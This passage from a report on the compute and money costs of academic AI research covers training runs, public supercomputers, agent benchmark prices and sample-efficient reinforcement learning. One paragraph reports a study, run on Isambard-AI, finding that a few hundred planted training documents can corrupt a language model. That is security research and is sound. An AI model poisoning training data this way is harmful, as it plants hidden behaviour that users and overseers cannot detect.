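| Pythia | 410 million | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |
| RoBERTa | 350 million | 100 | 50 | 23 |

These times are probably too short. Khandelwal and colleagues put the compute for Pythia-1B at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Four A100s would need 17.7 days for that at their rated speed, so an 18-day run would have to stay close to that speed throughout. Long training runs are usually much slower. The team gives 109 days for two RTX 3090s, but that much compute would take them about 157 days even at their rated speed. The operation count or the rated speed could be wrong, and timing only a few steps may also have made training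 look faster than it is. At half the rated speed, the run on four A100s would take about five weeks.

Even on the optimistic figures, most university researchers could not train models with several billion parameters. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model would take four A100s more than two months. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take eight H100s about a month, and few respondents could use even one H100. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore tested no larger models.

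The amount of training data can be as much of a barrier as model size. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model from Facebook, has an eighth as many parameters as Pythia-2.8B but takes longer to train because it processes about seven times as many tokens. OLMo-1B, a more recent open model, trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B. At Pythia-1B's training speed, it would need about 180 days on four A100s. A method that reached OLMo-1B's performance with a tenth of the tokens, and no extra passes over them, would cut this to 18 days, which makes the case for sample-efficient learning quite strong for models of this size.

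Training one model is rarely enough for research. To find out whether a new training method works better than an old one, a careful group might train three models with each, since results vary from run to run. On four A100s, these six runs would take 108 days for Pythia-1B and 18 days for the 160-million-parameter model. A PhD student could do a controlled pretraining study at the smaller size, but would then have to argue that the result holds for larger models.

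Few groups can run such comparisons, and Khandelwal and colleagues think the field would catch mistakes sooner if many small groups ran their own experiments. Their example is CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learns to match images with captions. Researchers credited much of its success to its contrastive training objective, which rewards the model for telling the right caption from wrong ones. In 2023, more controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit.

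Better hardware shortens training time but costs more. In September 2024, a machine with four A100s cost about $85,000. One with two H100s cost about $60,000 and could train Pythia-1B in 16 days, slightly faster than the A100 machine. The hardware cost of a single run on a larger machine was $600 to $800, assuming the machine lasts five years and is almost always in use. A department still has to pay the full purchase price upfront.

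### Public supercomputers in the UK

When Gelles and colleagues asked what governments should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Fewer chose data or technical staff. The UK has since supplied a large amount of compute.

The UK's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that companies and universities can use, began operating in July 2025. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, had about 5,448 Nvidia chips at the time, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. A smaller machine, Dawn, was at Cambridge, but the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith, also at Cambridge, instead.

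The government commissioned the consultancy London Economics to evaluate the programme's set-up and first phase of operation. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Around two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. These answers come from people who got time on the machines, so they provide little information about applicants who did not.

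During the evaluation period, the machines had enough capacity to meet demand. That is some evidence against an acute shortage, but London Economics added that "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". It linked the strain to new allocations, particularly those for start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund.

The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, describes a greater shortage of computing time. Its *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports close to 4,000 users and says that every call for access so far has attracted more requests than it could grant. The two accounts may describe different months, or both could be true of the same months if individual calls offered only part of the machine's time. Bristol is already planning a successor to Isambard-AI, so it has a reason to stress demand.

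A typical award is useful but modest. Under one call from UKRI, the UK's public research funder, an applicant can request 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, which is enough to run four to five GPUs continuously. If the chips match the H100s in Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, an award would cover about 13 runs of Pythia-1B or one run of Pythia-6.9B. The award includes no money, so a group without a researcher to run the experiments still has to find one elsewhere.

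Some projects get far more compute. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that one language-model team has used over half a million GPU-hours to study how much such models generalise from their training data and how much they memorise. A researcher with four GPUs would need more than 14 years to match that. A Manchester team needed only two days on an eight-GPU machine to retrain a weather model to map air pollution. Many of the better-equipped academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could have done that at their own university.

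Large public machines can also support research that doesn't aim to set records. The UK's AI Security Institute used Isambard-AI in a project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to test how easily someone could corrupt a language model by planting documents in its training data. The University of Bristol reports that a few hundred documents were enough, far fewer than the researchers had expected. The team needed control over the training data, which someone who only downloads a finished model doesn't have.

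In January 2025, the UK government promised to expand the programme's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). That is about 1.8-fold growth a year over five years. Frontier training compute has been growing much faster, so if the trend continues, UK academics would fall further behind the largest companies even with this expansion. They would still have far more compute than they do now, which may matter more for the research they can do.

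UKRI also plans to spend up to £250 million on cloud capacity for the programme. It is giving up to £60 million to two laboratories that aim to reduce how much compute AI needs, the approach the MineRL organisers favoured. University College London and Oxford will lead them. One laboratory will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without vast central computing facilities.

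#### The UK's demand forecast

A second government study, by the consultancy Technopolis, tried to estimate how much compute UK users need. Salmon reports that nearly half of the users Technopolis surveyed had access to local or private clusters, and that national facilities provided just under a third of academic usage. Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines, because of how it invited responses. The national facilities' true share of academic usage may therefore be lower.

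The headline forecast is much harder to believe. Salmon puts current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion hours would require nearly four million H100s running all year, about 700 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand, which would be about 5 billion hours, but all of Isambard-AI's chips running nonstop would provide only 48 million hours a year. At least one of these figures must be wrong or use a different unit, so the forecast is not a sound basis for estimating how much compute academics lack.

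Technopolis looked for signs of AI use in five years of publications and found the fastest growth, more than 200%, in the arts and humanities. AI researchers will increasingly have to share public machines with people who use AI to study other subjects.

### The National AI Research Resource in the United States

The US programme connects researchers with computing, data and models that other organisations supply. It began in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). It was due to end in January 2026, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is making it permanent and setting up an operations centre to run its portal and coordinate the suppliers.

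The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run that centre with $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for management and coordination, not research or new hardware, according to a summary of the call in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Proposals for the whole programme came to $2.25 billion when Gelles and colleagues wrote up their survey.

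Another NSF programme, announced in August 2026, aims to widen access through state and regional partnerships, starting with $100 million for ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If the hubs shared the money equally and spent nothing on buildings, power or staff, each could use its $10 million to buy 40 machines with eight H100s each, or 320 GPUs, at the 2024 price of about $250,000 per machine. A regional cluster of that size would be a big improvement for the professor with four gaming cards, but a much smaller one for a group that wants to pretrain a model with tens of billions of parameters.

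The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* concludes that both the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment.

### People and projects the surveys miss

Surveys of working researchers miss people who gave up. Gelles and colleagues accepted only people who still worked on AI at least some of the time. A professor who wanted more GPUs and moved to Google could appear in their data as an industry researcher with no complaints about compute, and a student who switched to another field would not appear. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only current academics, and Hao and colleagues contacted only people who had finished a paper.

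This also makes it harder to distinguish a shortage of talent from a shortage of compute. If people who know how to train large models leave universities partly because universities have too few GPUs, the colleagues who stay will report that they cannot find skilled staff. CSET's finding that most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave counts against this explanation, but the academics who answered had not left.

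Projects that nobody proposes are even harder to count. Gelles and colleagues asked about projects that people had rejected, revised or abandoned, which leaves out those they never considered. Someone who has worked with four GPUs for years may no longer think of experiments that need four hundred. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. A lack of compute had therefore influenced what this researcher studied, but they still had plenty of worthwhile projects to choose from.

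The rush to use Isambard-AI suggests that some demand for compute had gone unnoticed. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs it, said the number of users had grown faster than the centre or the government expected. "It was all pent up," he said. But people will sign up for a free supercomputer even when they could manage without one, and many of the users work on subjects other than AI research. One Bristol project, for example, uses cameras and AI to spot illness in dairy cows.

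Researchers could learn more from the oversubscribed calls by following up the applicants who narrowly missed out and comparing them with those who narrowly succeeded. If most of the unsuccessful applicants finished similar projects on their own university's GPUs, the shortage would look like an inconvenience. But if most dropped the idea or moved to a company, that would be much stronger evidence that a lack of compute limits what academics can find out.

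## What it costs to produce one benchmark score

Academics who never train a large model may still want to test one, and testing on newer benchmarks can cost as much as a small training run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the median cost of testing one system on each of seven benchmarks, and these medians add up to about $800. Khandelwal and colleagues put the hardware cost of pretraining a billion-parameter model at $600 to $800.

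### Why agents cost more than question lists

Older benchmarks for language models are mostly lists of questions. The model reads a short text and writes an answer. Newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it instructions, runs the tools and passes back the results.

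At each step of a task, the model usually processes everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The full record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 2.55 million tokens because it rereads the earlier steps at every later one. AI companies charge by the token, so long tasks quickly become expensive, even with a discount for text the model has recently processed.

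*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025), a paper from a Princeton-based project of the same name, reports the cost of testing nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each an attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. A benchmark score usually costs far more than that because many benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of tasks. Testing one agent cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, in which agents use websites. The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected those tests to cost about $20,000.

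HAL has grown since then. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 HAL runs covering 54 models, but only nine of those models have results on every benchmark. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because the tests are so expensive.

Spending more often did not improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher. Chance can easily produce a two-point difference on 300 tasks, so the two agents did about equally well despite the ninefold difference in price. On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper test scored as well as the most expensive one. A university group on a small budget can therefore get competitive scores if it knows which cheap combination of model and scaffold to use, but somebody has to pay for the tests that identify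 it.

### The price of larger tests

The EvalEval Coalition, which runs a shared archive of test results, compared the cost of many benchmarks in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The table gives some of its figures for testing one agent or network design once on a whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 |
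| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 questions that require web research | $7.80–$2,829 |
| The Well | 80 training runs on physics and biology data | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 |

PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1, model use cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Using a second model to grade the work against 8,316 criteria adds $1,320, and GPU time is an additional expense. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI also made a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200.

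Some of these tests suit universities better than their prices suggest. To test one network design on The Well, a researcher trains it on each of 16 datasets at five learning rates, for 12 hours each time. That takes 960 hours on one H100, so a group that already owns four H100s could finish in ten days without paying for GPU time. The Well may be easier to use than GAIA for the many academics who have idle or shared GPUs but no money for a company's API.

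The PaperBench figure also relies on o1, a model from 2024. A current model might do the same work for much less, but anyone who wants to check a company's claims about its newest model has to pay whatever the company charges for it.

### Eight repeats instead of one

Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it must succeed on all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed all eight times on fewer than 2% of tasks. A score of 25% therefore suggests that the agent can do some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, a difference that can't be seen from one attempt per task.

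Running all the original HAL tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, enough to buy nearly four of the $85,000 four-A100 machines that Khandelwal and colleagues priced for academic use. Evaluating one agent eight times on PaperBench would cost $76,000.

However, few research questions require this much repetition. At the median price of $163 per run of SWE-bench Verified Mini, a group could test two agents eight times each for about $2,600. Repeats are most useful when two scores are close or when the study is about reliability. A group that wants to rank every leading model with confidence would have to pay the larger sum.

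Kapoor and colleagues had money from Princeton and two outside funders, and OpenAI gave them API credits. Their project shows that a university team can run a large public leaderboard, but it relied partly on a company whose models it was testing. Errors also add to the cost. The team paid for tests with one TAU-bench scaffold, then had to throw out the results after discovering that the scaffold's example prompts contained test tasks.

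### How scores rise with the token budget

Developers and testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. Raising the limit increases inference compute, and sometimes the score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. When the record of a run became too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it was told after each one whether it was correct.

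The table compares scores at the upper end of the usual limits with scores at the raised ones.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
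| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains call for caution. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it was not. Even without that feedback, a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, which is more generous than an ordinary exam. When the team counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

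The gains in software are small mostly because the usual token limits are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising a lower limit, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, increased software scores by about 25%. A group that could not afford the usual limits would therefore report noticeably lower scores.

The cost of a high token limit depends on the model. At 16 million tokens each, 100 tasks would use 1.6 billion tokens. At 2025 input prices, that would cost $160 with Gemini 2.0 Flash ($0.10 per million tokens) and $24,000 with Claude Opus 4.1 ($15 per million). Discounts for cached input would lower both figures, while output tokens would raise them because they are priced higher.

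AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with how long the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long one takes billions. As benchmarks move towards longer tasks, testing will become more expensive unless token prices fall or agents need fewer tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a high limit. AISI estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete 80% of cybersecurity tasks that would take a person about two hours. With a limit of 50 million, it estimates the same success rate on tasks that would take 14 hours. A university that tests a new model on a small budget could therefore seriously underestimate what the model can do. It could still compare two models or scaffolds fairly at the same limit, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, provided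 it reports the limit and does not present the scores as the most the models can do.

Kapoor and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In 21 of 36 comparisons, raising the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model writes to itself before acting, gave an equal or lower score. But their high setting for Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. AISI allowed 16,000 per call, let agents work for much longer and gave them many chances to correct mistakes. Extra compute seems to help most when an agent can check its work and try again.

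### How much progress goes with higher spending

If developers raise benchmark scores partly by spending more per answer, some of the apparent progress comes from higher spending. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much. It combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what each model cost to test. Its largest set of results, 138 prices for 93 models, is for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

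They fitted two equations to the scores:

logit(score) = a + b × time

logit(score) = a + b′ × time + c × log(price)

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to get. The first equation measures how fast scores rose, and the second measures how fast they rose among models that cost the same to test. For models with the best score at their price, adjusting for price reduced the yearly trend from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending.

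The share is much smaller on the other two benchmarks. The same adjustment lowers the trend by 15% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 19% on SWE-bench Verified, although the SWE-bench figure comes from only 13 prices. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved models' mathematics and coding without directly making them more expensive to run.

The "half" figure is also an association and doesn't prove that the extra spending caused the gains. Newer models may be better for other reasons and also write longer answers. Adjusting for price doesn't change the trend among the seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, though seven is too few for a firm conclusion.

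In the same data, the price of reaching a given score has fallen about five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best available model has risen three- to 18-fold a year. A score that costs $2,829 to produce today might cost $280 to $570 next year, but the next record could cost far more than $2,829. The fall in price is well established for GPQA-Diamond and AIME, but the estimate for SWE-bench Verified is so uncertain that prices there may not have fallen at all.

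Falling prices help academics who can work a year behind the record, but a group that wants the record itself has to pay before prices fall. The wait was even shorter in mathematics, where Gundlach and colleagues found that a model costing $0.10 to test on AIME could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

The cost per task varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced the current version in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 58. In November, Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 at $0.14 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the same score for $0.41 per task. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost $6.95 per task, about 50 times as much as Muse Ember.

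Muse Ember costs $0.14 per task, so a PhD student could run 1,000 tasks for $140. The cost is low partly because Meta charges little for text the model has recently processed, and such text accounts for most of the cost in Artificial Analysis's agent tests. Muse Ember also writes only about a third as many tokens as Haiku.

About 60% of the Intelligence Index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. Outside researchers cannot rerun those tests on their own to check the scores, whatever their budget.

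### Smaller benchmarks

Researchers can also save money by using fewer questions. HELM, a large language-model benchmark that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Later work produced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less compute. Another team cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because models often differ on only a small share of the questions, and questions that every model answers correctly don't help rank them.

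Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have fewer tasks and each one requires a long run. Ndzomga tested a simple rule of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 for a task that half of the agents solve and 0.09 for one that 90% solve, so the first task is nearly three times as informative.

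The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In one of the harder checks, Ndzomga chose tasks using results from some scaffolds and then ranked agents that used a different one. The best method of choosing tasks still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate. A university could use a shortened benchmark to find out which of two methods works better, but not to claim an exact score on the full test.

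The rule works only if someone has already run the full benchmark on many agents, and it does not suit every benchmark. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, has just four tasks in the middle range.

Ndzomga studied expensive tests cheaply by analysing results that HAL had already published, from 242 evaluations that had cost about $46,000. Ndzomga got that figure by adding up the leaderboard's own records after it had grown, so it is not separate evidence for HAL's figure of $40,000, although the EvalEval Coalition calls it an independent reproduction. The coalition has proposed sharing detailed results in a common format, which would make more studies like this possible.

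### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used far more inference compute on one mathematics problem than an ordinary benchmark requires. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settles a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, quotes the company's account that the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. Producing and checking a formal version took another 17 hours.

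If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, their combined work would have taken one agent about 100 years. OpenAI described the effort as an evaluation of its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions with a $1 million prize each. The model was unreleased, so a university could not have paid for the same test even with enough money.

Yet Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working close to the same result. He and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Willison, they had a breakthrough on 15 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI launched its agents, and Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from their work. Because Alpöge works at Anthropic, this is an imperfect example of what academics can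 do alone. Still, OpenAI's run shows that 10,000 agents were enough to solve the problem in four days, not that solving it required that much compute.

### What sample-efficient training would save

Sample-efficient learning would leave most of these costs unchanged, because training on less data does not directly make a finished model cheaper to run. It would make testing cheaper if it achieved the same ability with a smaller model, and more expensive if it needed a larger one.

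Many benchmarks that involve training fix the training time in advance. The Well allows 12 hours for each training run, and MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours for each competition. A method that learned from fewer samples might score higher in that time, but the test would still use the same amount of compute.

Sample efficiency could save much more when researchers train agents by reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this training requires many attempts at complex tasks, so its cost probably rises with the cost of testing. At HAL's average of $1.84 a run, 100,000 practice runs would cost $184,000. A method that learned as much from 10,000 runs would save about $166,000, minus the cost of any extra computation on each run.

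## Reinforcement learning with a cap on samples

The MineRL organisers' argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning. At each step, the learning program, called an agent, receives an observation, such as a game image, and chooses an action. It begins with random actions, so it may take millions of steps before it earns much reward in an episode, or one attempt at the task. Two tests that limit the number of steps, one in Minecraft and one in Atari games, give a good idea of how far learning from fewer steps makes training affordable.

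### The 2019 MineRL competition

Teams in the 2019 contest had to train an agent to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. The agent first had to collect 11 other items, from a log to an iron pickaxe. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what it was carrying.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes rules that limited each agent to 8 million frames of practice, or about 110 hours of play, and six days of training on a fixed type of cloud machine. In the final round, the organisers trained each entry themselves, starting from random parameters, and changed the game's textures and controls so that teams could not tune their programs to the familiar version. They also deleted any submitted file above 4 MB, in case it contained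 a previously trained network.

The organisers supplied more than 60 million frames of recorded human play, over seven times as many as an agent was allowed to play itself. The contest therefore limited an agent's own practice much more strictly than its access to recorded data.

More than 1,000 people registered for the contest and made 662 submissions. Microsoft gave $500 of cloud credit to each of 50 people who said they lacked compute, and $1,500 to each of the leading teams from the first round. Some of those teams had computing time left over, so the contest seems to have been affordable.

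Agents earned 1 point for a log, with the reward roughly doubling with each later item, up to 1,024 for the diamond. Collecting everything except the diamond was worth 547 points. The winning team, CDS, averaged 61.61 points over 100 episodes. No team got a diamond, although CDS's agent at least once obtained the second-to-last item needed to get one.

CDS divided the task into subtasks and trained its agent on a mixture of human recordings and the agent's own play. According to *SEIHAI* (2021), a paper on a later MineRL entry, the method gradually discarded the poorer recordings. The runner-up, which scored 42.41, learned only by imitating people, without any practice. Of the top nine teams, the two that used no human data came eighth and ninth, scoring about 8 points each.

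The third-placed team reports in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) that ordinary reinforcement learning made its imitation-trained agent worse within the 8 million frames. The team fixed this partly by training repeatedly on stored experience and partly by stopping the agent from forgetting what it had learned.

All nine teams also simplified the agent's choice of actions. *SEIHAI* criticises the leading 2019 methods for relying on hand-made actions or rules that would not work in another game. In 2020 the organisers responded by scrambling the actions and item lists so that people could not read them. They also cut training to four days on one P100 GPU, which *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes as the upper limit of consumer hardware. After a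 disqualification, the best score that year was 39.55.

In 2021, the organisers added a track with no limit on practice, hardware or hand-written rules. In *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report that the track's winner found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, after 2.5 billion frames of practice. The same team scored 645.55 in this track and 22.97 in the capped track, where the winner scored 76.97. More practice was not the only reason for the difference, since the runner-up in the uncapped track wrote rules for every stage except chopping trees, and its agent found a diamond in 10% of its runs.

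The cap alone did not bring in more people or keep companies from winning. Participation fell from 1,115 people in 2019 to 468 in 2021, when researchers at Tencent won the capped track. Newcomers told the organisers that getting started had been too difficult in earlier years. For them, at least, the rules and the software were barriers in addition to the cost of compute.

### How researchers got the diamond

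*Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), a follow-up to CDS's method, reports the first diamond in the MineRL task. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) report in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that this method and a similar one succeeded in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, with simplified controls.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used far more data:

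1. They paid people to play Minecraft and recorded every key press and mouse movement.
2. On 1,962 hours of these recordings, they trained a network to work out from a video which keys the player had pressed. This is easier than deciding what to do next, because the network can also see what happened afterwards.
3. They used that network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web.
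4. They trained a larger network to imitate the players in those videos, which took about nine days on 720 V100 GPUs.
5. They improved a smaller version by reinforcement learning for 14 billion frames, 1,750 times the MineRL limit.

The resulting agent, VPT, found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 15% for people given the same goal. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage never produced an agent that could reliably collect wood.

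DreamerV3 needed much less. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained it from scratch, without human recordings, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practises inside those predictions. DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in each of ten separate runs of 100 million steps, and each run took 8.9 days on one A100. Three standard algorithms found none in the same number of steps.

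Hafner and colleagues contrast DreamerV3's one GPU with VPT's 720, each used for nine days. The true difference in GPU time is larger, since the 720 GPUs cover only VPT's imitation stage. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, about a fiftieth of VPT's rate. It did worse even though its episodes were up to three times as long and it could make tools with a single command, while VPT had to drag items around a menu with a mouse.

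Dreamer 4 went further in saving samples. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of the recordings OpenAI had paid for, with no practice in the real game. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. They say it used 100 times less data than VPT, based on the 270,000 hours of video OpenAI found on the web. Compared with the 70,000 hours left after OpenAI's filtering, it used about 28 times less.

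| Agent | Experience used | Hardware | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL winner, 2019 | up to 8 million frames of practice, plus human recordings | one cloud machine, up to 6 days | none |
| Uncapped MineRL winner, 2021 | 2.5 billion frames of practice | no limit | 21% |
| VPT, 2022 | 70,000 hours of video, then 14 billion frames of practice | 720 V100s for 9 days, plus the practice stage | almost 20% |
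| DreamerV3, 2023 | 100 million frames of practice | one A100 for 8.9 days | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 2,541 hours of recordings | 256 to 1,024 TPUs | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 saves samples but not compute. It never practises in the real game, but its world model has 2 billion parameters, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained their models on at least 256 of Google's TPU chips. DreamerV3 is the only agent in the table that found a diamond on hardware many university groups have, but it used more than 12 times as many frames of practice as MineRL allowed.

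The contest seems to have provided a problem and tools more than a solution. OpenAI trained VPT in the MineRL software, and Brandon Houghton, who helped organise the 2019 contest, worked on VPT. Hafner and colleagues also used MineRL to build their version of the task for DreamerV3. But neither VPT nor DreamerV3 divides the task into subtasks by hand, a method that helped teams win under the cap. VPT relied on scale, while DreamerV3 came from an existing line of research on world models.

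### Two hours of practice at Atari

Atari 100k gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each chosen action lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. The human tester whose scores serve as the standard also had about two hours to practise. Researchers convert an agent's points into a human-normalised score:

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

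A score of 0% means the agent does no better than random play, and 100% means it equals the human tester. The average can be misleading because a few games allow very high scores. In Breakout, random play gets 1.7 points, the human gets 30.5, and an agent called EfficientZero gets 414.1, which gives EfficientZero a score of about 1,430%. That game accounts for more than a quarter of EfficientZero's average across all 26 games. Researchers therefore also report the median, or the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all runs.

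#### SimPLe

SimPLe, the 2019 method that introduced the benchmark, learned to predict the next images of a game from the agent's actions. The agent then practised inside this predicted video. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that an agent with a world model needs the real game only to learn how the game works, and can do its trial and error in the model. The agent takes fewer steps in the real game, but the computer has to generate every simulated step.

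*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a median score of only 14.4% for SimPLe. Other researchers soon got comparable results without a world model by retuning Rainbow, a descendant of the early Atari-playing program DQN. Part of the supposed need for so many samples had come from settings that weren't chosen for small amounts of data.

#### EfficientZero

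Ye and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, developed EfficientZero from DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero chooses a move by using a learned model to look ahead along many possible sequences of actions. With only two hours of play, its model was too inaccurate for this to work well. EfficientZero made three changes:

- It added a self-supervised loss, a training target that comes from the data itself. After predicting the next state of the game, the network compares its prediction with its own encoding of the image that actually followed. The comparison gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, while the reward is just one number and often zero.
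- It predicted the total reward over the next few steps, rather than the reward at each one. In Pong, it is easy to tell that a player is going to miss the ball, but hard to tell on exactly which frame the point will be lost.
- It corrected for old experience. Stored games show the results of an earlier, weaker agent's choices, so EfficientZero used fewer real steps from older games and estimated the rest with its current model.

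The median score rose to 109.0% and the mean to 194.3%. This was the first agent to beat the human average with so little practice, although it beat the human in only 14 of the 26 games. Without the self-supervised loss, the median fell to 34.0%. Removing one of the other two changes instead lowered it to 55.2% or 83.6%.

Each training run took seven hours on four GPUs. MuZero had needed 12 hours on 64 TPUs, though it trained on many more samples. A largely academic team therefore set a record on a respected benchmark using hardware that many universities own.

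#### BBF

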